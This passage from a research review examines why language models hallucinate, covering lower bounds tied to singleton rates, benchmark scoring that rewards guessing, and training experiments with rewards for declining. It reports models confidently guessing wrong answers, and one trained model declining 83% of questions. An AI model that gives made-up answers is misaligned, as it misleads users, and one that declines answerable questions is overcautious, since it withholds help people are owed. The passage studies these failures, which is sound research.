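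The theorem therefore explains the tendency to produce a plausible date without any information, which an assistant may have inherited from its base model. It gives a minimum error rate for the assistant only if someone also measures the assistant's δ, and none of these studies did. Researchers have tested the trade-off between errors and calibration by deliberately miscalibrating small models.

### Asking twice

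Experiments can partly show how far an assistant's error rate can fall without changing its training data. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested four assistants on all of SimpleQA, a set of questions chosen to be hard for older models. Each model answered every question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If it judged that they did, the first answer counted as its reply. Otherwise the reply was "I don't know".

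The paper reports accuracy and a net score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. Subtracting the net score from accuracy gives the error rate to within about a percentage point.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct after check | Wrong after check | Declined after check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
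| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check cut errors by about two-thirds in three of the models and by a third in Claude Opus 4.5, which was already declining to answer a third of the questions. Each model also lost roughly one correct answer for every two to four errors removed.

If a calibrated model guesses evenly among 365 dates, its two guesses will agree only once in 365 times on average. The check would therefore remove almost every error of the type that the floor describes. The errors that remained, on 9% to 20% of all questions, are mostly wrong answers that a model gave twice. Some could be false beliefs from the training data, and others could be guesses at missing facts by an overconfident model that always picks the same answer. The removed errors could also include both missing facts and poorly learned ones,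 since a model that has only partly learned a fact will also give varying answers. The experiment can't separate these two causes, but it shows that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 could have avoided most of their errors on this test with the knowledge they already had.

Kalai and colleagues also reran SimpleQA on o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Their figures differ somewhat from those in OpenAI's earlier summary. In a second run, they told the models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess if unsure.

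| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

One added instruction raised GPT-5-mini's error rate from 21% to 77%. The model answered about 62 more questions in every 100 but got only about 6 more right, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have answered wrongly. Its training data, and therefore its singleton rate, were the same in both runs, so no single number computed from the training data could account for both error rates.

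### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Even if a model can decline questions it is likely to get wrong, many assistants don't. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way developers test models. Most tests score accuracy, giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a stranger's birthday has one chance in 365 of earning the point, and declining has none, so guessing earns a higher score on average however unsure the model is.

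Penalising errors changes this. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and declining earns 0, an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − L(1 − p). It is worth giving only if p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Exams have long used penalties like these. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, so that a model can adjust to it, and that developers should do this in the tests they already use rather than in special hallucination tests that few people look at.

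They tested this on the same four assistants. Stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's net score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With one exception, the models declined more questions as the stated penalty rose, but they still declined far too few. Without the consistency check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher.

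To show how common accuracy scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four leaderboards in June 2025. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4 and a fair reply with hallucinations scores 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may score lower than a made-up answer.

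This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but much weaker evidence about how many hallucinations it causes, because the paper has no training experiment that measures this. Some of the ten tests concern programming or mathematics, where a model is rarely missing an arbitrary fact. The incentive also can't be decisive, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declines most SimpleQA questions and scores below o4-mini on accuracy. In its summary for general readers, OpenAI writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage guessing, which is more careful than the *Nature* title's claim that accuracy scoring "incentivizes hallucinations".

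### Training under different scoring rules

The direct test is to train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *TruthRL* with two small open assistants, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Both rules gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, but one gave −1 for declining to answer and the other gave 0.

The training used a reinforcement learning method that samples several replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know". Under the first rule, both score −1, so neither is reinforced. Under the second, the wrong answer scores −1 and "I don't know" scores 0, which is above the average of −0.5, so training makes declining more likely. If the group also contains a correct answer, both rules favour that answer. Declining disappeared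 almost completely under the first rule.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison of the same two models on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Its accuracy rule scored everything except a correct answer as 0 instead of −1, which has the same effect within a group. The table shows the share of questions each model got wrong, with the share it got right in brackets. The figures from Wei and colleagues are averages over four sets of questions, answered without access to search results.

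| Study | Model | Before this training | Accuracy rule | Rule with credit for declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Llama | 53% (32%) | 63% (37%) | 21% (31%) |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen | 61% (23%) | 71% (29%) | 13% (19%) |
| Gao and colleagues | Llama | 55% (39%) | 44% (56%) | 12% (35%) |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen | 45% (23%) | 63% (37%) | 5% (12%) |

In each row, the two trained models share the same pretraining data, but their error rates differ by 32 to 58 percentage points. The singleton rate can't explain that difference.

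Accuracy scoring didn't always increase errors, however. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, Llama initially declined only 6% of questions, so it had few refusals that could become errors. It also learned to answer many more questions correctly, and its error rate fell by 12 points. Qwen initially declined a third of the questions, and more than half of the answers that replaced those refusals were wrong. The two studies had conflicting results for Llama on Natural Questions, where Wei and colleagues found a small rise in errors, from 49% to 53%. The harm from accuracy scoring seems to depend on how often a model declined beforehand and how much it can still learn.

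Before the experiments began, all four models were also wrong on 45% to 61% of questions. Their developers had already post-trained them, so these figures can't show how many of the initial errors came from pretraining and how many from earlier rewards for guessing.

Rewarding caution can make a model decline too often. In the study by Gao and colleagues, Qwen declined 83% of Natural Questions under the rule with credit for declining, and its accuracy fell by almost half. They traced this to groups of sampled replies that contain only wrong answers and refusals, which are common early in training and always favour refusal. A model can end up declining everything, at which point all replies in a group score the same and learning stops. Their remedy rewards a refusal only if none of the sampled answers to that question was correct, and penalises it otherwise. It also begins with a stage that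 mainly rewards correct answers. With this method, Llama's error rate fell from 55% to 17% and its accuracy rose from 39% to 43%.

Other training experiments are consistent with this. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that doesn't punish expressions of uncertainty. A model trained with it declined to answer 55% of the factual questions in PopQA, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of the reward for declining controls the trade-off between accuracy and errors, and that a moderate reward works best for larger models.

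These experiments mostly used small models and short questions. They show that a scoring rule can change an error rate by tens of percentage points, but they don't show what share of a commercial assistant's errors came from the scoring rules its developer used.

Other evidence suggests that stated penalties alone are unreliable. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested leading models on standard benchmarks with explicit permission to decline and warnings of severe penalties. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time. Even a penalty of 100 points rarely led models to decline school maths problems. At that penalty, a model that is right 90% of the time and never declines loses an average of 9.1 points per question. The models in the *Nature* experiment did respond to stated penalties, but on factual questions, where models may be better at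 detecting their own uncertainty.

The same paper then reports on a family of models trained with different penalties for wrong answers. Each did best when tested at a penalty close to the one used in its training. Kalai and colleagues had hoped for a single model that adapts to any stated penalty. They also acknowledge that users rarely state one, so an assistant usually has to rely on the balance between guessing and declining that its developers trained into it.

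## Singleton rates and hallucination in controlled experiments

An experimenter who writes the training data can set its singleton rate directly and see whether the hallucination rate changes with it. Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first systematic tests of this kind in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, and PNAS published a later version of the paper in February 2026.

### Film facts and a slope of one half

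Their simplest model is a bigram model, which picks each item based only on the one before it. They trained it on 10,000 film facts, each with six parts: an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. To vary the singleton rate, they repeated some facts more than others. In most tests, the number of copies followed a Pareto distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. The model then generated new entries, and they counted any entry that matched no real film as a hallucination.

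The hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50% as the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%. The 2025 version, which drew 5,000 training examples from a list of 20,000 facts, showed a similar linear relationship, with a hallucination rate of about 45% at a singleton rate of 80%. In both versions, the hallucination rate rose by roughly half a percentage point for each percentage point increase in the singleton rate.

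If the premises of the 2024 bound hold, a perfectly calibrated model must have a slope of about one, and a lower slope is possible only if miscalibration makes up the difference. The table shows how much miscalibration the bound requires for a slope of exactly one half, with 10,000 training examples and a sampling term of 0.062.

| Singleton rate | Hallucination rate | Least miscalibration the bound allows |
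|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 25% | 19% |
| 100% | 50% | 44% |

Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate without their intervening to cause it. One would expect this of a model that learns by counting. In a sample full of singletons, each fact seen once makes up 1 in 10,000 of the training data, but its average share of the source is smaller, because facts missing from the sample account for much of the source's probability. The model therefore gives too much probability to the facts it has seen.

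The slope measures how this type of model, on these data, divided the singleton rate between hallucination and miscalibration. Other models would divide it differently. A program that only repeats its training data has a slope of zero, and the memorising program Kalai and Vempala constructed has a slope close to one. So a slope of one half doesn't mean that missing facts cause half of the errors, and it gives no reason to expect a large model with a 20% singleton rate to have a 10% error rate.

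The singleton rate alone was neither a lower bound on the error rate in these experiments nor an estimate of it. At a singleton rate of 80% and a hallucination rate of 45%, dividing the first by the second would attribute 178% of the errors to missing facts. After subtracting miscalibration, the lower bound was much smaller than the singleton rate.

### What else changed with the singleton rate

The bigram model can also get a film's year wrong when the training data include the correct entry. It chooses the year by looking only at the genre, so it can give *Dune: Part Two* the year of another science-fiction film. Miao and Kearns report that n-gram models with longer contexts hallucinated less when everything else stayed the same, so some of the errors came from the bigram model's short context.

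These errors probably also rise with the singleton rate. When a few films fill most of the training data, their sequences of entries dominate the counts and the model seldom mixes two films together. When every film appears once, the model has to choose among many continuations. Miao and Kearns give a similar explanation for the strength of the trend under the Pareto distribution. A high singleton rate thus comes with both a large missing mass and data that is hard for a weak model to memorise, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

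The link with hallucination was weaker for other distributions. When the number of copies of each fact was drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the singleton rate stayed between about 70% and 90%, and its link with hallucination was weak. The range was narrow because of how the training data were sampled. If 20,000 facts are equally common and the training data contain 5,000 draws, about 78% of the draws will be facts that occur once, regardless of the average number of copies.

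The 2025 version also tested Gemini, Google's language model, by putting more than 1,000 invented statements in its prompt. Each one described a meeting on a numbered day in an invented city and ended with a random code. Under the Pareto distribution, hallucination rose consistently as the singleton rate in the prompt went from 10% to 90%, but under the Gaussian distribution the two were unrelated.

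No model could guess a random 16-byte code, so this test meets the premise about arbitrary facts almost perfectly. But the facts were in the prompt, where the model could have copied them. The results may reflect how well Gemini continues the pattern in its prompt, repeating statements when the prompt is full of repeats and producing new ones when nearly every statement is new. They are weak evidence about facts missing from its training data.

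### Fine-tuned models and repeated examples

The PNAS version moved closer to current practice by testing T5 and GPT-2, two language models from 2019. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on synthetic biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Hallucination again rose with the singleton rate.

Miao and Kearns did not fit the bound as an equation for predicting hallucination, because the fitted coefficients changed with the model and the data. The singleton rate and miscalibration each have a coefficient of exactly one in the theorem only because the theorem states a minimum. An equation fitted to T5 on those biographies could be badly wrong for a different model.

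They also tested the trade-off between hallucination and calibration by repeating part of the training data. In the bigram experiments, they added one extra count for each of a chosen number of examples. Miscalibration jumped after they repeated the first 312 of the 5,000 examples, and hallucination fell by up to half, with the largest reductions at high singleton rates. When they repeated all 5,000, both measures returned to their starting values, since doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

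In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples cut hallucination by about 40%. The timing of the repeats during training also mattered, but it had opposite effects in GPT-2 and T5, so a schedule that works for one model may not work for another.

Miao and Kearns count singletons before repeating any examples, so the singleton rate stays fixed. Counting them afterwards would lower the rate only slightly. If 5,000 of 10,000 examples are singletons and a developer repeats a random 500, about 4,750 singletons remain among 10,500 examples. The rate falls from 50% to about 45%, a relative drop of about 10%, which is far smaller than a 40% cut in hallucination.

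The results support the claim that a model can trade calibration for accuracy. They also led Miao and Kearns to question the common practice of removing nearly all duplicates from training data. However, the bigram model could write about any film, and repetition made it write more often about films it had learned about. A user who asks for a particular birthday fixes the subject, and repeating other people's birthdays in the training data won't supply a missing one.

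### Materials and DNA

Uzunoglu and colleagues controlled the singleton rate in much larger and newer models, mainly to study discovery, which in their theory depends on the same missing mass as hallucination. They fine-tuned two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, and varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps.

In one task, the models had to name a material's chemical formula from its elements, its properties and a description of its crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed. The training data came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test used materials that first appeared in its September 2025 copy. In the other task, the models had to find a single change to a 200-base stretch of DNA that would produce a given pattern of activity in three cell types. An answer counted as a discovery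 if it matched the recorded one exactly.

Discoveries rose with the singleton rate in both tasks and both models. In one test of gpt-oss-20b on materials, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts was 21.3% at a singleton rate of 0%, 22.5% at 50% and 27.8% at 100%.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also measured hallucination in the materials task. When the test questions came from the same 2024 database as the training data but covered materials left out of training, discoveries and hallucinations both increased with the singleton rate. On the 2025 materials, discoveries increased and hallucinations fell as the rate rose. Nearly all of the model's answers there (98% to 99%) were new whatever the singleton rate, so a higher rate could only change how many of the new answers were correct. The 2025 questions came from a different distribution, which the singleton rate of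 the training data doesn't describe.

Hallucinations also increased on questions about materials that were in the training data. Those errors can't come from missing facts, because the training data included every correct answer. A high singleton rate seems to have made the training examples harder to learn.

The experiments also defined singletons differently from the theorem. In the materials task, a singleton was a set of elements that occurred in only one training example. Water and hydrogen peroxide both consist of hydrogen and oxygen, so a training set with one example of each would contain no singletons, although each formula occurs once. In the DNA task, a singleton was a sequence that shared no more than 150 bases with any other. Both definitions measure how closely related the examples are, while the theorem requires the number of times each fact occurs.

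The training sets were also not the random samples that the Good-Turing estimate requires, because Uzunoglu and colleagues chose examples to reach each singleton rate. They did rule out one alternative explanation, that sets with more singletons merely covered more combinations of elements. In a further test, every training set had 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 combinations, and discoveries still increased with the singleton rate. At a rate of 0%, each combination occurred twice. At 40%, 4,000 combinations occurred once and 1,000 occurred six times.

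Another of their results is hard to explain through missing mass. They trained gpt-oss-20b on a fixed set of materials and DNA data, varying only the singleton rate of the DNA data. Materials discoveries generally increased with that rate, though unevenly. The singleton rate of DNA sequences can't estimate how many materials are missing from a database. Perhaps varied examples of any type teach a model to propose new answers instead of repeating familiar ones.

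Repeated training weakened the pattern. When gpt-oss-20b was trained on the same 4,000 examples three or five times instead of once, calibration error grew with the singleton rate of the original data, while discoveries stayed roughly flat. Miao and Kearns also found that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. With a single pass, calibration error stayed nearly constant, so whether it rises with the singleton rate depends on how long the model is trained.

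### From small models to large ones

The experiments show that changing the singleton rate can change how often a model hallucinates. The direction of the effect is likely to carry over to larger models that write freely from data like their training data, but its size probably won't.

Two models trained on the same corpus, with the same singleton rate, can have very different error rates if they differ in size. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) compared 38 models on scholarly references and found that recall depends on both the number of parameters and how often a topic appears in the training data. Larger models gained mostly on less-cited topics, and T5-Small is tiny by current standards. The formula fitted to size and frequency explained only about 60% of the variation among the 16 models used to derive it.

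Fine-tuning also differs from pretraining because the model has already learned a great deal, and the singleton rate covers only the new data. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), cited by Uzunoglu and colleagues, found that models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning and hallucinate more once they have learned them. This effect, which the bounds don't model, may partly explain a rise in hallucination after fine-tuning on unfamiliar biographies.

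The synthetic facts were also unusually clean. Each film entry had a fixed format and one wording, and the experimenters could check outputs against a full list of true facts. Real text includes obituaries, paraphrases, copies and errors. Clean data are the right choice for testing a theorem, but they remove the complications that make its lower bound hard to calculate for a real model.

### Singleton rates in real training data

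A direct comparison would need the singleton rate of some type of fact in a real pretraining corpus, and nobody seems to have published one. Commercial developers keep their training data private, but a few open corpora are searchable. Three studies have counted something close to what the theorem requires.

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data are public. They searched the whole pretraining corpus for the exact names of people, places, concepts and other entities, and selected those that appeared only once. On multiple-choice questions about these entities, the smallest model was right 54% of the time and the largest 68%, compared with 25% for random guessing. A single mention is often enough for a model to recognise the right answer, though picking from a list is much easier than recalling a fact such as a birthday.

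Ye and colleagues counted names, which can't stand in for facts, as the example of Chloe's obituary showed. They also chose equal numbers of rare and common names, so their sample can't show what share of the corpus is singletons.

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, came closer by counting facts. For each question in BEAR, a test of general knowledge, they counted the sentences in English Wikipedia that named both parts of the fact, such as "Boeing 747" and its manufacturer. This method counts some sentences that mention both names without stating the fact, and misses sentences that use a pronoun for one of them. The larger obstacle is that BEAR's designers chose the facts, so the share of questions with one matching sentence is not the singleton rate, which is a share of everything the corpus states.

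Search tools for open corpora don't solve the problem by themselves. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) used an index that counts exact copies of a sentence in the OLMo 2 corpus and in the Pile, an older open corpus. The index misses copies that differ by even a quotation mark or line break, so its counts understate how often a model saw the text. Exact matching works even less well for facts, which can be worded in many ways.

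A researcher could estimate the singleton rate for birthdays by drawing 1,000 documents at random from those in an open corpus that state somebody's birthday, then searching the rest of the corpus for the same person's birthday in any wording. The estimate would be the share of documents with no match, and if it were about 20%, its standard error would be 1.3 percentage points. Missed paraphrases would raise the estimate, and duplicates left in the corpus would lower it. Because OLMo 2's weights are public too, the researcher could also measure δ and the error rate on birthdays in the model trained on that corpus, then calculate the floor and the excess for this one type of fact.

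## Errors on facts that appear in the training data

Models often invent references to books and articles. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites studies that found fabrication rates from 18% to 95%, depending on the model and on how the researchers asked for references. Facts missing from the training data should cause few of these errors, because authors and indexes repeat references to real works.

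Facts missing from the training data may explain some of the wrong details in references to real articles, but they don't explain invented titles. Models get the title right most often and the DOI, a code that identifies the article, wrong most often. A DOI is nearly arbitrary, and fewer texts repeat it than repeat the title, so the singleton rate could be much higher for DOIs than for titles.

### Poor models

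Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor models may cause invented references, and they distinguish two ways a model can be poor. Some types of model can't represent a pattern at all, just as no straight line can separate the inside of a circle from the outside. Others could represent the pattern but fit it badly after training.

Letter counting is one example. Anyone who can spell SPELL can see that "There are 3 Ls in SPELL" is false, but a language model receives tokens instead of letters. If LADDER arrives as the two tokens LAD and DER, the model receives two code numbers and can count the Ds only if it has learned how each token is spelled. Counting follows a rule, so no arbitrary fact is missing and the lower bound for arbitrary facts is zero.

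Kalai and Vempala suspect that models get references wrong because of limited capacity. A model can have more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than there are articles and still lack room for the references, because the same parameters have to store everything else. *Predictable Confabulations* cites work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who estimated that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 16 billion bits. If, for illustration, 100 million articles each took 200 bits for the title, authors, journal and year, they would need 20 billion bits, which is more than that model could hold but only about 2.5% of the capacity of a model with 405 billion parameters.

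The results in *Predictable Confabulations* fit this account. Each model listed ten references on each of 24 topics, and an automatic service checked them against scholarly databases. The table shows the results for three sizes of Meta's Llama models.

| Parameters | References verified in full | References not verified |
|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 72% | 13% |
| 70 billion | 63% | 18% |
| 8 billion | 30% | 42% |

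Most of the remaining references were real papers with some wrong details, or cases that needed a human check. If Meta trained all three models on much the same text, gaps in that text can't explain why the smallest model had 29 percentage points more unverified references than the largest.

The smallest models mostly filled in a template. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were Robert Dahl's book *Polyarchy* with different years. One of the study's authors co-founded the checking service, but the other four tested it on 288 references and found that it never certified a fabricated one as real.

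### Tracing errors to the training text

*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to connect hallucinations with training data. Its 10,923 prompts covered nine tasks, and 14 models from 2023 and 2024 gave about 150,000 responses to them. Programs split each response into single claims and checked each one against a source such as the index of Python software packages. The checks that relied on language models agreed with human judgements 83% to 92% of the time.

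They then searched large collections of web text for a sample of the errors and defined three classes:

- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the training data.
- **Type B:** an incorrect fact was in the training data, or a correct one that the model took out of context.
- **Type C:** neither was there, and the model overgeneralised.

An error can contradict some of the training data and match other parts of it. For instance, a corpus may contain news articles that correctly give Barack Obama's birthplace as Hawaii and conspiracy websites that give it as Kenya.

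The table shows the average share of false claims in GPT-4's replies, excluding refusals, and what the searches found. The searches covered errors from several models, and Ravichander and colleagues did not trace errors for every task.

| Task | False claims, GPT-4 | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Python code that imports packages | 4% | Corpora contained 38% to 72% of invented package names, depending on the model (B) |
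| Summaries | 3% | 83% of errors misread the supplied text |
| Simplified texts | 5% | Corpora contained 65% of the checkable invented terms |
| Biographies | 13% | No search |
| Yes-or-no answers with reasons | 86% | For US senators, corpora commonly contained the correct college (A) |
| Counting items that meet a condition | 63% | No search |
| References for false claims | 33% | No search |
| Requests for more items than exist | 65% | No search |
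| Meetings between people who lived at different times | Confirmed 3 of about 1,500 | For three other models, few B errors |

The 86% has little to do with missing facts. A third of those prompts ask whether a number is prime, and another third ask whether a list of flights in the prompt connects two cities, so both can be answered by following rules. The remaining third ask whether any senator from a given state attended a given college. The correct answer is always no, but models often named a senator and stated the wrong college for that person. The corpus used for the Llama models commonly contained the senator's correct college.

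### Which of these errors a floor could cover

A lower bound based on missing mass could cover only type C errors. If the correct fact was in the training data, the memorising model described earlier would have repeated it. This includes facts that occurred only once, since the theorems don't force a model to get those wrong. The theorems don't cover type B errors because they assume that every statement in the training data is true and that a fact keeps its meaning when a model repeats it.

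Many type C errors don't qualify either. A model that describes a meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died before Nietzsche was born, makes the same error as one that describes an invented species. Invented package names are similar. AI2's OLMo invented 73 different names in the experiment, and 45 of them were absent from its training corpus. But a programmer's question usually has a solution that uses real packages, which the corpus may well describe. The share of type C errors is therefore only an upper limit on what missing facts explain.

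The searches can also put errors in the wrong class. OLMo was the only one of the eight models in the package search with a public training corpus. Ravichander and colleagues searched C4, an open collection of web text, for the Llama models and OpenWebText for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These collections may lack facts that were in the actual training data, or contain facts that were not. The samples were also small, with 25 to 73 invented names per model.

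A match in the training data doesn't show that the model learned the error from it. One of the invented package names was "container", which any large collection of web text is bound to include. Some matches weren't errors. Programmers who use the Django REST framework do write `rest_framework`, but the package index lists it under another name, so the checker counted it as invented. A search for exact wording also misses facts that the text only implies, so some type A errors get counted as type C. Ravichander and colleagues say that finding the causes would require experiments that add or remove particular training documents.

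### How often a model needs to see a fact

*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) comes closer to such an experiment because it uses models with a known training corpus. The models, a family called nanochat, are small and were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of 97 million educational web documents. Gu, Jedidi and Lin took about 14,000 questions from two standard tests, Natural Questions and SQuAD, searched the collection for passages containing each answer, and used a language model to reject coincidental matches. The collection contained answers to 66% of the questions from Natural Questions and 71% of those from SQuAD.

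The largest models, with about 2.2 billion parameters, answered only 27% to 28% of the Natural Questions whose answers were in the collection, and 21% to 23% of those from SQuAD. They were right more than twice as often when over 50 documents contained the answer as when one to five did. The search seems to have sorted the questions well, since a slightly smaller model got only about 1% of the questions without answers in the collection right. Gu and colleagues don't separate wrong answers from refusals, so the other 72% or so of the Natural Questions can't all be counted as hallucinations. The search also covered the whole collection, and a model trained on only part of it would have seen fewer of the answers.

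References show a similar pattern. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, had GPT-4.1 produce 100 references in 20 areas of computer science and compared them with the real records. Accuracy rose with a work's citation count, and above about 1,000 citations the details matched the records almost word for word. In *Predictable Confabulations*, the real papers that Llama 3.1 8B listed had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for those listed by Llama 3.1 405B.

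These figures suggest that models need far more than two mentions to recall a reference reliably, but they probably overstate how many. Citation counts are only a proxy for mentions in the training data, and a model asked for ten relevant papers tends to list famous ones even if it knows others.

Facts that appear in the training data more than once, but too rarely for a model to learn them, can raise its error rate well above the lower bound. Suppose the training data lack the answers to 5% of birthday questions and give the answers to another 20% between one and ten times each. The model has learned half of that 20% and all the more common birthdays, and it guesses otherwise. It will be wrong about 15% of the time, but the lower bound is only about 5%, so missing facts account for a third of the errors.

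Model size and the frequency of a topic in the training data can partly make up for each other. According to the formula fitted in *Predictable Confabulations*, a model that scores 0.50 out of 1 on a topic would score about 0.81 if it were ten times larger, and about 0.61 if the topic had ten times as many papers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change, the subject of about 1.2 million papers. It scored 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, the subject of 32 papers. Some of those 32 papers may have been missing from its training data, and the study can't separate the effect of missing papers from that of poor learning. The study is also correlational, and the number of papers on a topic is a rough measure of how often a model saw any one of them.

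Accuracy also depends on which name a question uses for its subject. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Pythia-12B, an older model with public training data, was more accurate when its data mentioned the subject more often, and also when the data used the name in the question more often. A fact about Mumbai can be common in the data even if few texts call the city Bombay. Counting such facts under both names together would give a low singleton rate, even though the model might fail when asked about Bombay.

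### Learning plateaus

A model can also see a fact many times before it begins to learn it. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models, most with 44 million parameters, on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as birth date and employer, with varied wording and order. The tests used sentences about each person that the model had not seen, so it couldn't succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

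The model learned in three phases. It quickly learned how common each value was overall, such as how many people were born in each city. Its accuracy on individual people then stayed near zero for a long time. Finally, it began to learn which facts belonged to whom. The length of the second phase was almost proportional to the number of people.

If training stopped during the plateau, the model would resemble the uniform birthday model described earlier, which is calibrated but nearly always wrong, no matter how often each birthday appears in the training data.

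Zucchet and colleagues traced the delay to the model's attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier words affect the next one. The model must learn to use the person's name when it predicts the birth date, and until then the training signal barely reaches the name. The plateau disappeared when they trained a new model with attention patterns copied from one that had already passed it.

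Uneven data shortened the plateau, because frequent repetition of a few people helped the model form the necessary connections, but the model then learned the rarest people more slowly. Training first on a small group and then on everyone gave better results than training on everyone throughout. The best training data for reducing errors on rare facts may therefore differ from the random sample of the source that the theorems assume.

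A model can also lose facts it has learned. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training only on biographies of new people, accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies only partly prevented this. Forgetting is probably milder in commercial models, because this sudden switch is harsher than ordinary pretraining and the models tested were tiny. An error caused by forgetting would still look like a type A error in a corpus search, as would an error on a fact that the model stores but can't retrieve.

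### Falsehoods in the training data

Training data contain false statements, and a model that predicts the data well will repeat some of them. Researchers call these imitative falsehoods, and Kalai and Vempala accept them as one cause of hallucination. Suppose 100 documents give an actor's birthday and ten of them give the same wrong date. A calibrated model will give the wrong date about 10% of the time. The singleton rate in this example is zero because the birthday appears in more than one document.

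If the ten documents give ten different wrong dates, the 2024 method, which counts statements, treats each date as a fact that occurs once, so the singleton rate rises. The 2025 method counts questions, and the data contain 100 answers to this one, so the rate stays at zero. Many typing errors could therefore make the 2024 method overestimate the missing mass.

Type B errors in *HALOGEN* are only weak evidence of how much false training text matters. Ravichander and colleagues examined the matching documents for five invented packages per model and found names that were correct in their original context. Some were private modules within one project, some belonged to discontinued packages, and others were parts of another package or came from a different programming language. The models had repeated these names in the wrong context, so removing false documents from the training data wouldn't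 have prevented the errors.

### Errors against a supplied document

A summary needs no facts beyond the text in the prompt, and Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for models to make errors in summaries. They point out that when OpenAI released GPT-4, it reported a larger fall in these errors than in errors about the wider world.

Models still make errors on facts that appear in their training data. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 unsupported claims in summaries by the better models in their study. In 83 of them, the model had misread the source, often by naming the wrong person or giving the wrong action. The other 17 came from outside the source, and OLMo produced 11 of those. Some of these 17 could be true, because the study counts any claim the source doesn't support as a hallucination.

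Supplying the answer reduces errors in small models but doesn't eliminate them. When Gu and colleagues gave the 2.2-billion-parameter models a passage that contained the answer, accuracy on Natural Questions rose from about 28% to 52% or 53%, and almost half of the answers were still wrong or missing. The passages came from the training collection, so the improvement can't come from new facts. Adding irrelevant passages reduced accuracy. Kalai and Vempala propose a similar remedy for invented references, which is to let the model consult a database built only from its training data.

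The models also did better on supplied passages when the training data contained the answer, so familiarity seems to help with reading as well as recall. Familiarity with the names may matter less. *MemoReason* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 100 documents and on versions of them with invented names in place of the real ones. The frequency of the real names in the training data did not clearly predict the difference in accuracy, although a sample of 100 documents could miss a modest effect.

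Differences in error rates between models are the best evidence that these errors come from the models themselves. In *HALOGEN*, every model summarised the same news articles, and the share of unsupported claims ranged from 2% for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B to 70% for Alpaca 7B, a small model from 2023.

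## Facts a model stores but fails to recall

A search of the training data can show that a fact was there, but not whether the model learned it. A model that answers a question wrongly may never have stored the right answer, or it may have stored it but be unable to produce it for that question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two cases in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*

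### Testing whether a fact is stored

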